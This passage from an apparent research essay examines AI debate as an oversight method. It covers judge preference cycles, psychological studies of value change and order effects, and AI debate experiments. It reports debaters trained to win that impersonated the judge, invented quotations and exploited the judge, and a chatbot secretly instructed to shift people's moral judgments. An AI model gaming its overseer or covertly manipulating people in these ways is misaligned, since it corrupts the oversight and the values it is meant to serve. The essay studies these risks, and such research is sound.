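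One person's cycles may be weak, even if they aren't rare. Weak cycles would help less than one might expect, because the lottery depends only on the ratios between the judge's margins. If she preferred Bali to Alaska with probability 0.504, Crete to Bali with 0.502 and Alaska to Crete with 0.501, the debaters would still name Alaska 2/7 of the time, Bali 1/7 and Crete 4/7.

A debater loses much less by being predictable when the preferences are weak. With the original numbers, an opponent can win 70% of debates against a debater who always says Bali, but with the weak preferences the opponent can win only 50.2%. Training would then hardly discourage a debater from saying Bali every time, so the answer might depend on how the model happened to start out.

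This hardly matters for a holiday, because someone so evenly split would probably enjoy any of the three. It matters more when the judge is evenly split between a child and five strangers, because she may care a great deal about both and be unable to decide.

### Checking whether the judge has settled

Irving and colleagues proposed checking whether the judge is still changing her mind at the end of the debate. This seems like a good way to find cycles, but they did not run the check.

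The check would catch a cycle if the debaters could keep naming new destinations. The judge would switch to Bali, then Crete, then Alaska, for as long as they continued. But under the original rules the debaters have to keep their answers. If Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, the judge moves to Bali once and stays there, since she prefers it to Alaska. Her opinion is stable, so the debate passes the check, even though she would have rejected Bali if anyone had mentioned Crete.

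When the debaters answer in turn and the judge has the original probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, Alice does best to say Crete, because Bob's best reply, Alaska, beats it only 60% of the time. Developers who compared many such debates would therefore see the second debater win 60% of them. Irving and colleagues expected an advantage like this to be measurable. If the debaters answered simultaneously, each would win half the time, but the judge's values would still be inconsistent. The only remaining sign of this would be that the system gives different answers when asked the same question again.

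A more direct check is to ask the judge to compare pairs of options and look for cycles in her answers. Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, a cycle of any length implies a cycle of three options. With 20 destinations, comparing all 190 pairs would show whether she has a cycle. This is feasible for a list of destinations, but not for questions with an unlimited number of possible answers.

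A debater could do part of this if the rules let it answer "you have no best destination". The opponent could refute that only by naming a destination that beats all the others, and the debater could then name one that beats it. In this case, speaking second helps the debater who is right.

The judge might revise one of her three preferences to break the circle, but the best destination would then depend on which one she revised. If she decides she prefers Alaska to Bali after all, Alaska beats both of the others. If she reverses her preference between Bali and Crete, the best destination is Bali, and if she reverses the one between Crete and Alaska, it is Crete. Each debater therefore has a reason to persuade her that the mistaken preference is the one that counts against its answer.

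## How people respond when shown their own inconsistencies

Psychologists have been confronting people with inconsistencies in their values since the 1960s, and their findings bear on whether a debater can steer the judge this way. In most of these experiments, only the experimenter chose what to point out, so they are evidence about what a debater could do without an opponent.

### Freedom first, equality eleventh

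The social psychologist Milton Rokeach wanted to make people aware of inconsistencies already in their values that they had never noticed. Y's debater does the same when it reminds the judge of the patient. Researchers before Rokeach had usually got people to act against their values, or told them that people who mattered to them held different values.

*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes Rokeach's procedure. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values by importance. The experimenter then showed them the average ranking of 298 students there, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while civil rights activists ranked it above freedom.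 The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to everyone's freedom but their own. The students compared their own rankings with both tables.

This single session had lasting effects. Over the next 15 to 17 months, the students generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, while a control group did not. Their racial attitudes also became more egalitarian than the control group's. As late as 21 months after the session, they were more likely than the control group to have done things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

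A student who ranked freedom far above equality could have resolved the conflict by ranking freedom lower, or decided there was nothing wrong with caring most about their own freedom. On average, the students instead ranked equality higher, as the experimenter's comments suggested they should.

McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered. He randomly assigned about 300 white students to a control group or to one of four versions of the session, and asked them to rank the values again four weeks later.

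| What the students received | Places higher than the control group that they ranked equality |
|---|---|
| Their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation | 1.87 |
| Other students' rankings and the interpretation | 0.82 |
| Their own and other students' rankings, which they had to interpret themselves | 0.28 |
| Their own rankings and the interpretation | 0.25 |

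Only the full version had a clear effect. The 0.82 was borderline, and the other two differences were well within chance.

Students who had to interpret the tables themselves hardly changed, although they had the same data. A fact about someone's values may therefore have little effect until somebody explains what is supposed to be wrong with it. In a debate, that explanation would come from a debater arguing to win.

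McLellan thought the students already saw themselves as egalitarian, and that the interpretation stopped them from avoiding an uncomfortable discovery. He did not think the experimenter was persuading them. The interpretation did little without the data about other students, and simple conformity seems unlikely because the average student ranked equality low. But the students may have been imitating the activists in the second table.

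### Limits on the direction of change

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested whether the change depended on how students saw themselves. He studied students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th. He expected this low ranking to clash with some students' self-image and to fit that of the others. Five weeks after the same kind of confrontation, only the students with the expected clash ranked equality significantly higher.

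McLellan also describes an attempt by another researcher, Waddell, to make Black students at a southern university more militant. Waddell told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first seemed to care more about peace than about the oppression of Black people. Students he tested immediately afterwards differed from a control group in how they ranked the two values he had targeted, but other students he tested three or six weeks later did not. Waddell took this as evidence against Rokeach's theory. McLellan attributed the result to Waddell misjudging how the students saw themselves and asking them to give up something very important to them.

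So there is some evidence that an experimenter can make lasting changes to people's values only in some directions. This is reassuring about the long-term effects of debates on judges, but less so about verdicts. The judge decides within minutes of hearing the reminders, and at that point the values of Waddell's students had also shifted. And if she sees herself both as someone who stands by people in need and as someone who counts every life equally, her self-image is compatible with either project.

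A later experiment pushed values in opposite directions. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, had 175 students at Cardiff University rank 16 values. They then showed most of the students a made-up average ranking for the university, with one type of value at the top, and asked them to explain why students cared about those values. Finally, everyone ranked 16 other values. The table gives the average change in rank.

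| Type of value promoted | Values of the same type | Values of the opposing type |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +2.3 | −2.6 |
| Self-interest | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Openness to change | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| Tradition and order | +2.7 | −2.2 |

In the control group, no type moved by more than about a quarter of a place. The experimenters' choice therefore determined which way people's values changed, even between direct opposites like self-interest and concern for others.

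This evidence about selective exposure is weaker than it looks. The rankings were false, so an opposing debater could have refuted them. The students were also comparing themselves with their peers rather than finding a contradiction in their own views. Finally, the researchers measured the change in the same session, whereas Grube waited five weeks, so the two results may well be compatible.

The opposing values also fell, even though the researchers had promoted only the other side, and this matters more for debate. In the five-tensions example, each tension had a fixed weight, and a debater could only add weight to its own side. But if praising loyalty to identified people also makes the judge care less about numbers, X's debater reduces the weight of Y's best argument before Y's debater makes it.

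### One case against a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that people in life-or-death situations should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives," which is very similar to the judge's P1. Most people strongly agree with this principle, but most also think it is wrong for a doctor to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

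In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. For one group, the last story was about the organs, and the control group never saw it. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle, by moving a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer. The people who read about the organs agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 about six hours later. These are fairly large effects for psychology.

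In a second experiment, the researchers asked some people about the principle only after the delay. Among them, a random person from the control group would agree more with the principle 67% of the time than a random person who had read the organ story, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The figure was about 80% for people who had also rated the principle straight after reading the stories.

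Nobody told the participants in either experiment that their views conflicted. McLellan's students needed an explanation, but the conflict here is easier to see, so a debater might only have to mention the right case.

These results warrant caution because about two thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the second part. Those who returned had given roughly the same initial ratings as those who didn't, but the 67% comes from a comparison of only 53 people. The wording of the principle is also ambiguous. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have realized that "whatever means necessary" included killing someone. The story would have clarified for them what they were agreeing to, and a debater that did this for the judge would be helping her.

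The experiments also tested only whether participants would change their view of the principle, because they had already judged the story. If they had committed to the principle first, some might have decided that the doctor should take the organs, though probably not many.

X's debater could use the organ story against P1, and Y's debater would look for a story in which saving the most people seems obviously right. Horne and colleagues did not test whether such a story would restore people's confidence in the principle. They suggested that people with very strong convictions might deny that the case falls under the principle at all, which is one of the replies an opposing debater could offer the judge.

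### Philosophers and the order of cases

If seeing both sides is enough, the order in which people see them should not matter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this with a pair of cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People usually think pushing the hiker is worse than diverting the boxcar.

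The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which people saw cases contrasting the two changed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the most striking result, 62% endorsed the doctrine after one order and 46% after the other.

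Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants rated how bad each action was from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning worse. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, after Push or a similar case in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

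Schwitzgebel (2012) explained the pattern on his blog. People who see Switch first say that diverting the boxcar is fine but still refuse to accept pushing someone, so they treat the two cases differently. People who see Push first condemn killing one to save five, and this makes them more critical of diverting the boxcar. Among those who saw Switch first, 24% rated the two cases the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

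This is a problem for the four-step argument that opposed debaters cancel out selective exposure, because that argument assumes the judge's verdict depends only on which tensions she has heard. Everyone in the study saw both cases, yet for at least a fifth of them the order determined whether they treated the cases alike. If the judge responds in the same way, a debater that loses because of the order has no new tension left to show her.

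The order of the cases affected philosophers who specialized in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion about the cases, at least as much as the others. The researchers asked half the participants to reflect on each case, to consider how they would respond to different versions of it, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds for the first case, but the order still affected them just as much. This is only weak evidence about a judge who spends an hour on a debate, since a minute and a half is not much time to revise one's moral views.

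The result about principles did not replicate. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. These numbers would be unlikely if the effect were as large as it was in 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that they had also changed the experiment, and that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones. So there is good evidence that order affects judgements about cases, and mixed evidence that it affects the principles philosophers hold.

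Which cases people see may affect the principles they endorse more than the order of the cases does. Some participants saw Push and others saw the version with the lever. The doctrine of double effect treats these two cases alike, because both use a death as a means. Yet 60% of non-philosophers who saw Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who saw the lever version. Philosophers showed a similar but smaller difference that could be due to chance, though the choice of case did affect their views on whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way.

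### Two wordings of the same choice

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether a rival framing can undo the effect of the first framing. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky response when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved.

Everyone then saw a second disaster with the other wording. Their answers shifted towards those typical of the wording they had seen first, as if they had anchored on their first answer. For example, people who had started with "die" were more willing to take the risk in the "saved" version than people who had started with "saved". Seeing a second framing may therefore narrow the gap between the wordings without removing the influence of the first.

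These responses may be more reasonable than they seem. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. The safe option would then be better in the first wording and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because, if it were right, people should respond to each wording the same way whether they see it first or second.

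In a debate, one debater could describe the prevention programme by the people it would save and the other by the people who would die without it. The judge would hear both descriptions of the same programme, whereas the participants were comparing different disasters and had no one to tell them that the wordings were equivalent. Debate might therefore help, though telling participants to consider other descriptions of the case did not.

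### When the verdict changes the evidence

A judge's opinion also affects how she evaluates what she hears. Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave people a legal case with conflicting arguments. Changing one piece of information led more people to decide for the side it favoured, and it also changed their views on the other disputed points, even those that had little or nothing to do with it (Simon, 2004).

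Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found similar shifts using a factually complex legal case. People's decisions followed from the evidence, but their evaluations of the evidence also moved towards the decision they were starting to favour. When people changed their minds, their evaluations changed to match. Varying the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof changed how many people decided for each side, but not the pattern of shifts.

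The participants had arguments for both sides, so hearing both does not stop people from discounting what contradicts their opinion. Suppose the patient and the miner each have a weight of 4 for the judge, but she takes 1 off anything that contradicts her current opinion. If Y's debater speaks first, she starts to favour Y, the miner's weight against Y drops to 3, and Y wins. If X's debater speaks first, X wins. The result depends on who speaks first, even though both debaters have raised their best tension.

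The shifts could also hide how close the decision was. A judge with evenly balanced values might finish the debate with a firm opinion because she had come to see the miner's rescue as a special case and the child's illness as less urgent. She would pass the check that Irving and colleagues proposed, since her opinion would no longer change with each new statement. A high standard of proof would not help much either if her evaluations shifted enough to meet it.

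These experiments concerned legal cases, and moral commitments may be harder to move, as judgments about the Push case were in the trolley experiments. But the judge's commitments are probably least firm where she is most torn, and the debaters also have the most to gain there.

### Opposed political messages

Experiments on political framing more closely resemble a debate between two equally matched debaters. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, compared people who heard one frame with people who heard two opposed ones. A single frame could pull people towards its side, but when people heard both, their positions followed their underlying values more closely.

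Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also varied the strength of the frames, which other people had rated beforehand. Opposed frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. When one frame was stronger, it could sway people who had heard both. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) tested competing messages spread over time. People tended to give more weight to the latest message because the effect of earlier ones had faded. Those who formed firm opinions as the messages arrived held more stable views and relied more on what they had heard first.

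Hearing both frames brings people closer to their own values, which is the most encouraging result here for debate. But these frames appealed to different values and did not expose contradictions between people's own commitments. Someone who cares more about free speech than about safety can hear both frames and follow her priorities. The judge with money for one project has no settled priority between her principles, and each reminder gives her a reason to abandon one of them.

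When people side with the stronger of two frames, their judgment may also be distorted, as it can be by a vivid reminder. Their ratings of how persuasive a frame is do not show whether they care more about its subject or just find it more vivid.

Speaking last is probably less of an advantage in an hour-long debate, because the judge has little time to forget what came before. The trolley cases suggest that, over a few minutes, an early answer can have more influence than a later one. So it is hard to predict whether speaking first or last would help a debater more, and having two opposed debaters doesn't guarantee that the two advantages balance.

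### Testing both sides at once

Researchers could test neutralization more directly by combining these designs. They would find people who hold commitments like the judge's and randomly divide them into five groups:

1. One group hears only about a case like the patient's.
2. One hears only about a case like the miner's.
3. One hears about the patient and then the miner.
4. One hears about the miner and then the patient.
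5. One spends much longer going through all the relevant commitments, with the order varied at random.

If the first two groups mostly choose different projects, selective exposure works. If opposed debaters neutralize it, the third and fourth groups should choose each project about as often as the fifth. Agreement between the third and fourth groups alone would not show neutralization, because both could be missing the same important tension.

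The comparison with the fifth group is the hardest part because those people would also have to hear the tensions in some order. If the order still changed their answers, the researchers would have no single standard to compare the debates against. Choosing the participants could also affect the result, because the researchers would have to ask people about their principles and past judgments to find the conflicts. In Horne and colleagues' experiments, judging one story was enough to change people's opinion of a principle.

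## What AI debate experiments on moral and contested questions found

The closest evidence on whether AI debaters cancel each other out comes from experiments on moral dilemmas and disputed facts. In factual disputes, researchers can check whether a debate moved the judge towards the truth. Moral dilemmas have no known correct answer to check against, so researchers can only check how much the verdict depends on things that should not matter, such as who speaks first.

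### Debates on subjective questions

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the researchers collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral scenarios such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four AI models for their own views: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model answered every question five times, and again after the researchers reworded it. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

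The models then debated each other in every pairing, each taking three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which answer was right. The questions had no correct answers to score its verdicts against.

In sequential debates, the second speaker had a clear advantage. It won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, so if order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 160 or more only about 4% of the time.

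Some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from the answer it defended rather than from speaking second. The first speaker chose which answer to defend, and the second had to defend the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge who disagreed with its own view, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. It often switched to the answer that the described judge would like. But the real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. So the first speaker often defended an answer that suited an imaginary judge, which left the second speaker with the answer that the models themselves tended to prefer. The researchers changed which model opened the debate, but if both models chose the same answer, the first speaker defended it both times.

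The simultaneous debates avoid this problem because each model defended both answers to every question. In these debates, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4, or just over 70% overall.

Yet the judge usually gave the same answer to a question, whoever was debating it. Its most common answer to a question made up, on average, 84.5% of its verdicts in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancy. A judge tossing a coin would average about 58% over the 24 simultaneous verdicts on each question and about 64% over the 8 consultancy verdicts, so the difference in consistency between debate and consultancy is larger than the raw percentages show.

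The researchers took this consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But the debaters' skill mattered too. Every model defended both answers equally often, so a judge that never changed its answer would have given each model half the wins. To win 70%, even if o3 won every debate in which it defended the judge's usual answer, it must have won at least 40% of those in which it defended the other one. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure is at least 60%.

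Across all six pairings, the judge departed from its usual answer in 15.5% of simultaneous verdicts. By the same arithmetic, wins by the stronger debater account for at least 14 of those 15.5 percentage points. So the judge mostly kept its usual answer when the debaters were about equally good, and often changed it when one was much better.

But a steady verdict is weak evidence that the debaters cancel out selective exposure. Some questions were easy, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe, and the researchers probably removed some of the hardest when they dropped questions on which models wavered. The debaters may also have raised much the same considerations every time and missed the same ones. And the researchers never asked the judge for its opinion before the debates, so they could only infer it.

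The judge's answers varied more in consultancy, where one model argues without an opponent, than in debate. This suggests that an opponent limits how far one-sided argument can move a judge. But the judge could also ask questions in consultancy, so the missing opponent was not the only difference.

All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had earlier endorsed. The researchers count this as support for the refutation advantage, but a simpler explanation is that the judge, also a language model, probably shared many of the debaters' views, so sincere debaters may just have been defending positions the judge already favored.

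By late 2026, all five models were several generations old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that frontier models now persuade people better than skilled human persuaders do. Newer debaters might move a judge further, but newer judges might be harder to move, so it is hard to predict how the results would change.

### The effect of order varies

Order also matters when models discuss a dilemma without a judge. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The posts had no correct answers to score against. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed them in pairs until they agreed or reached a round limit.

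When both models answered at once, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 often adopted the verdict it had just read. It agreed with Claude in the first round on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude answered first, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

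The values the models cited shifted along with their verdicts. After switching sides, Claude and Gemini often appealed to personal autonomy, which GPT-4.1 had raised and they had not. One would expect this if an argument changes how much weight a model gives each consideration, and such a change would be a problem for the four-step argument for neutralization. But the models may only have been repeating the language of the side they had joined.

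Other experiments also found an advantage for the first speaker. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones took turns answering benchmark questions that had correct answers. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes discussions of questions without correct answers between models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the group's attitudes initially leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first. This difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks, so longer debates may reduce the first speaker's advantage.

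In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, human judges who took no part in the debate seemed to favour the first speaker. They named the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This counts against the guess that a separate judge favours the last speaker, while models that have to agree with each other defer to the first. But the comparison is shaky because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each one, so the debater accusing the culprit may have had easier stories when it spoke first.

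### Disputed facts

The best evidence that an opponent offsets one-sided persuasion comes from questions with correct answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In debates, one copy argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The table shows how often the judges were right.

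| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The overall advantage of debate was statistically significant, though the advantage among sceptics alone was not.

The most relevant cases are those where the judge started out right and an AI argued for the wrong answer. A single AI adviser talked these judges out of the right answer about half the time. In debates, where one side always argued for the wrong answer, judges abandoned a correct answer only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on their initial confidence. An opposing debater might have a similar effect on a moral question. But the debaters in this experiment could cite research showing that a claim was false, and no research can show that the judge is wrong to care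 about the patient.

Carro and colleagues, who include many of the researchers behind *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, also used questions with correct answers. Debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

They also instructed some AI judges to start with a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed as follows:

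| Starting belief | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

A single adviser moved this judge away from its starting belief, whether that belief was true or false. Two opposed debaters left it slightly more attached to the belief. If the judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* behaved the same way, its steady verdicts may show only that debate preserved its starting opinion. That would be a problem if the opinion overlooked some of the tensions in the judge's values. But other models differed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates when it started with a false belief.

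Opposed debaters do not guarantee accurate judgments on factual questions either. In the detective debates, each side opened with facts selected to favour its case, and neither could invent evidence. People still named the culprit only about half the time, hardly better than guessing between the two suspects. These cases were hard because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had found most suspicious. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but there is no physical evidence to focus on when the question is about values.

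### Training debaters to win

The debaters in all these experiments were following instructions. Training on the judge's verdicts could make them much better at selective exposure.

In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without an opponent fooled the judge by adding passages to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. Training it against a critic raised its best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

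But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problems even with a word limit, including when it was told to confirm correct solutions. It invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The researchers could detect the exploitation because they had an answer key. When the model trained without an opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. On a question of values, developers would see only the rising reward and might conclude that training was going well.

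In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. Debate gave better verdicts than consultancy for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony.

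Debates about values might meet the second condition, because the judge can check a reminder about the patient against her own memory. The first condition is harder to apply. A debater may be better than the judge at finding tensions in her values, but it is unclear what would make the debater better at deciding what she should do about them. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions without checkable answers.

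*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer to training on values. The researchers had a model argue about moral dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables*, compare its own arguments in pairs, and learn from the results. The model became more decisive but also easier to sway. A judge trained this way might give firm verdicts that still depend heavily on what the debaters choose to raise.

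### What nobody measured

None of these experiments identified which of a judge's commitments conflicted, so none could test whether two debaters cancel out selective exposure of those commitments. They also had no way to compare the verdicts reached after debate with the verdict of a judge who had considered everything relevant.

Studies of single chatbots can show whether something like selective exposure changes people's moral judgments, but not whether an opposing chatbot would cancel the effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how wrong an action was and then discussed it with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. The chatbot stressed considerations such as foreseeable harm to raise a rating, and considerations such as motives and pressure from the situation to lower one. This method is close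 to selective exposure, and it moved people's ratings in the intended direction.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing from political values shifted the attitudes of 336 participants. Participants with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched. The finding about extreme views was exploratory, but if it holds, selective exposure would work best on judges who are already torn.

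*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate moral arguments without an answer key. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then answered critical questions about their reasoning, and were scored on how well they defended their verdicts. This method can catch a debater that contradicts itself or relies on a false premise. But by design, a defence based on consequences and one based on duties can both score highly, so the debaters for X and Y could both pass while the judge still heard about only half of the tensions in her values.

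### An experiment that would test neutralization

The five-group experiment proposed for psychologists uses fixed reminders about the patient and the miner. To test debate itself, researchers would have to know in advance what the AI debaters could raise, and then let them choose what to raise.

1. Participants rate about 20 principles and judge about 40 short cases, with unrelated questions mixed in. They answer some of them again a week later, and the researchers keep only the commitments that stayed the same.
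2. For each participant, the researchers list the tensions that bear on a choice like the one between X and Y. They select people who have at least two tensions favouring each project.
3. Two weeks later, they randomly assign these people to one of the six conditions below. The delay gives people time to forget the questionnaire, which might itself have changed their views.
4. Each person chooses a project and says how confident they are. They answer again after another two weeks.

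The last column gives invented results to show how to interpret the experiment.

| Condition | What the judge reads | Share funding Y |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | Only the description of the projects | 55% |
| X alone | The debater for X | 30% |
| Y alone | The debater for Y | 75% |
| X then Y | Both debaters, with X's speaking first | 55% |
| Y then X | Both debaters, with Y's speaking first | 45% |
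| Full disclosure | Every listed tension in neutral wording and random order, with no time limit | 65% |

In this example, a single debater can move the share funding Y by 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%. With two debaters, their order moves it by only 10 points, and the average over both orders is 50%. But people who considered all their tensions funded Y 65% of the time, so the debate is off by 15 points. Someone who looked only at win rates would miss this error, because the debaters have equal chances of winning.

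The researchers should also vary which debaters receive the list of tensions. If both have it and the debate still differs from full disclosure, something other than ignorance must be the cause, such as a lack of time or the way the debaters frame the tensions. If only one has it, the experiment measures how much unequal knowledge of the judge matters. If neither has it, they have to guess or ask the judge questions, which is probably closest to how debate would work in practice.

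Comparing averages could miss errors that offset each other. If the debate wrongly led ten people to fund X and ten others to fund Y, the overall share funding Y would be the same as under full disclosure. To reduce this risk, the researchers could group people with similar lists of tensions and compare the shares within each group.

The experiment would need about 1,700 people per condition, or roughly 10,000 in all, to show with reasonable confidence that debate and full disclosure agree to within 5 percentage points. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants. Using an AI judge would be much cheaper, and researchers could put the same model through every condition from an identical starting point, which is impossible with a person. An AI version would be a sensible pilot, but it could not replace the human experiment because people and models responded so differently in Carro and colleagues'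 experiments.

The researchers could begin with debaters that only follow instructions, then repeat the experiment with debaters trained to win. A trained debater might learn which true reminders make people drop a commitment, and its opponent might not have an equally effective reminder.

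## Debate rules that could limit selective exposure

How far a trained debater can exploit such reminders depends partly on the debate's rules, which developers can change. Some changes only make the debate fairer to the debaters, while others could bring the verdict closer to the one the judge would reach after weighing all the tensions in her values.

### Speaking at the same time

The simplest change is to have the debaters write at the same time, or to draw lots for the order. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements because earlier experiments suggested that judges favour the second speaker, and they also swapped the order in which the two arguments appeared. Over many debates, this stops either side from benefiting from its position.

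Randomizing the order does less for an individual judge, who still has to read one statement first. If she would fund Y after reading about the patient first, and X after reading about the miner first, a random order leaves her decision to chance. Running the debate once in each order would at least reveal that her decision depends on the order. Irving and colleagues note that this doubles the amount the judge has to read. A person would also remember the first debate during the second, but an AI judge can start afresh each time, so developers could treat a question as open whenever its two verdicts differ.

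Simultaneous debate has other drawbacks. Irving and colleagues expected it to be noisier or harder to learn, and in the holiday example it led both debaters to pick destinations at random. It can also suit some debaters better than others. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, GPT-4o did much better when the models spoke at the same time and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they took turns, although the overall ranking hardly changed.

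### A shared list of tensions

In the five-tension example, giving each debater two turns led to the wrong project because X's debater had no turn left to raise its last tension. A third turn would have fixed this, but developers don't know how many turns a judge's values will require. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate ending when one debater resigned because it no longer expected to change the judge's mind. Under this rule, X's debater would not resign while it still had a tension that would win, but a debater that can always find one more reminder would never resign.

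Long debates are also hard to follow. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. This would be enough to judge a game of Go, because an amateur can check that each move is legal and then count the final score. But it would be a bad way to judge values, because the judge might accept one principle in statement 5 and a conflicting one in statement 80 without seeing them together.

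The debaters would make better use of the judge's attention if they built a shared list of tensions before arguing. They would take turns adding one tension each, in a neutral sentence, until neither wanted to add more. A debater who would lose on the current list has a reason to add whatever is missing, and a sentence takes far less of her attention than a turn. The judge in the five-tension example would see all five before anyone tried to persuade her.

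Two copies of the same model could still overlook the same tension, and the arguments that follow could change how much the judge cares about each principle. A debater could also hide a strong tension among fifty trivial ones. Capping the list would bring back the problem of running out of room, so it might be better to let the judge strike entries she doesn't recognize as conflicts.

Someone also has to write the sentences on the list. "You cut off a patient to build roads" and "you moved money from one patient to road safety" describe the same decision. If the debaters can't agree on the wording, the list could include both versions. It is unclear how much this would help. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues added jargon or padding to one side's arguments but left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to object.

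### Comparing flaws on both sides

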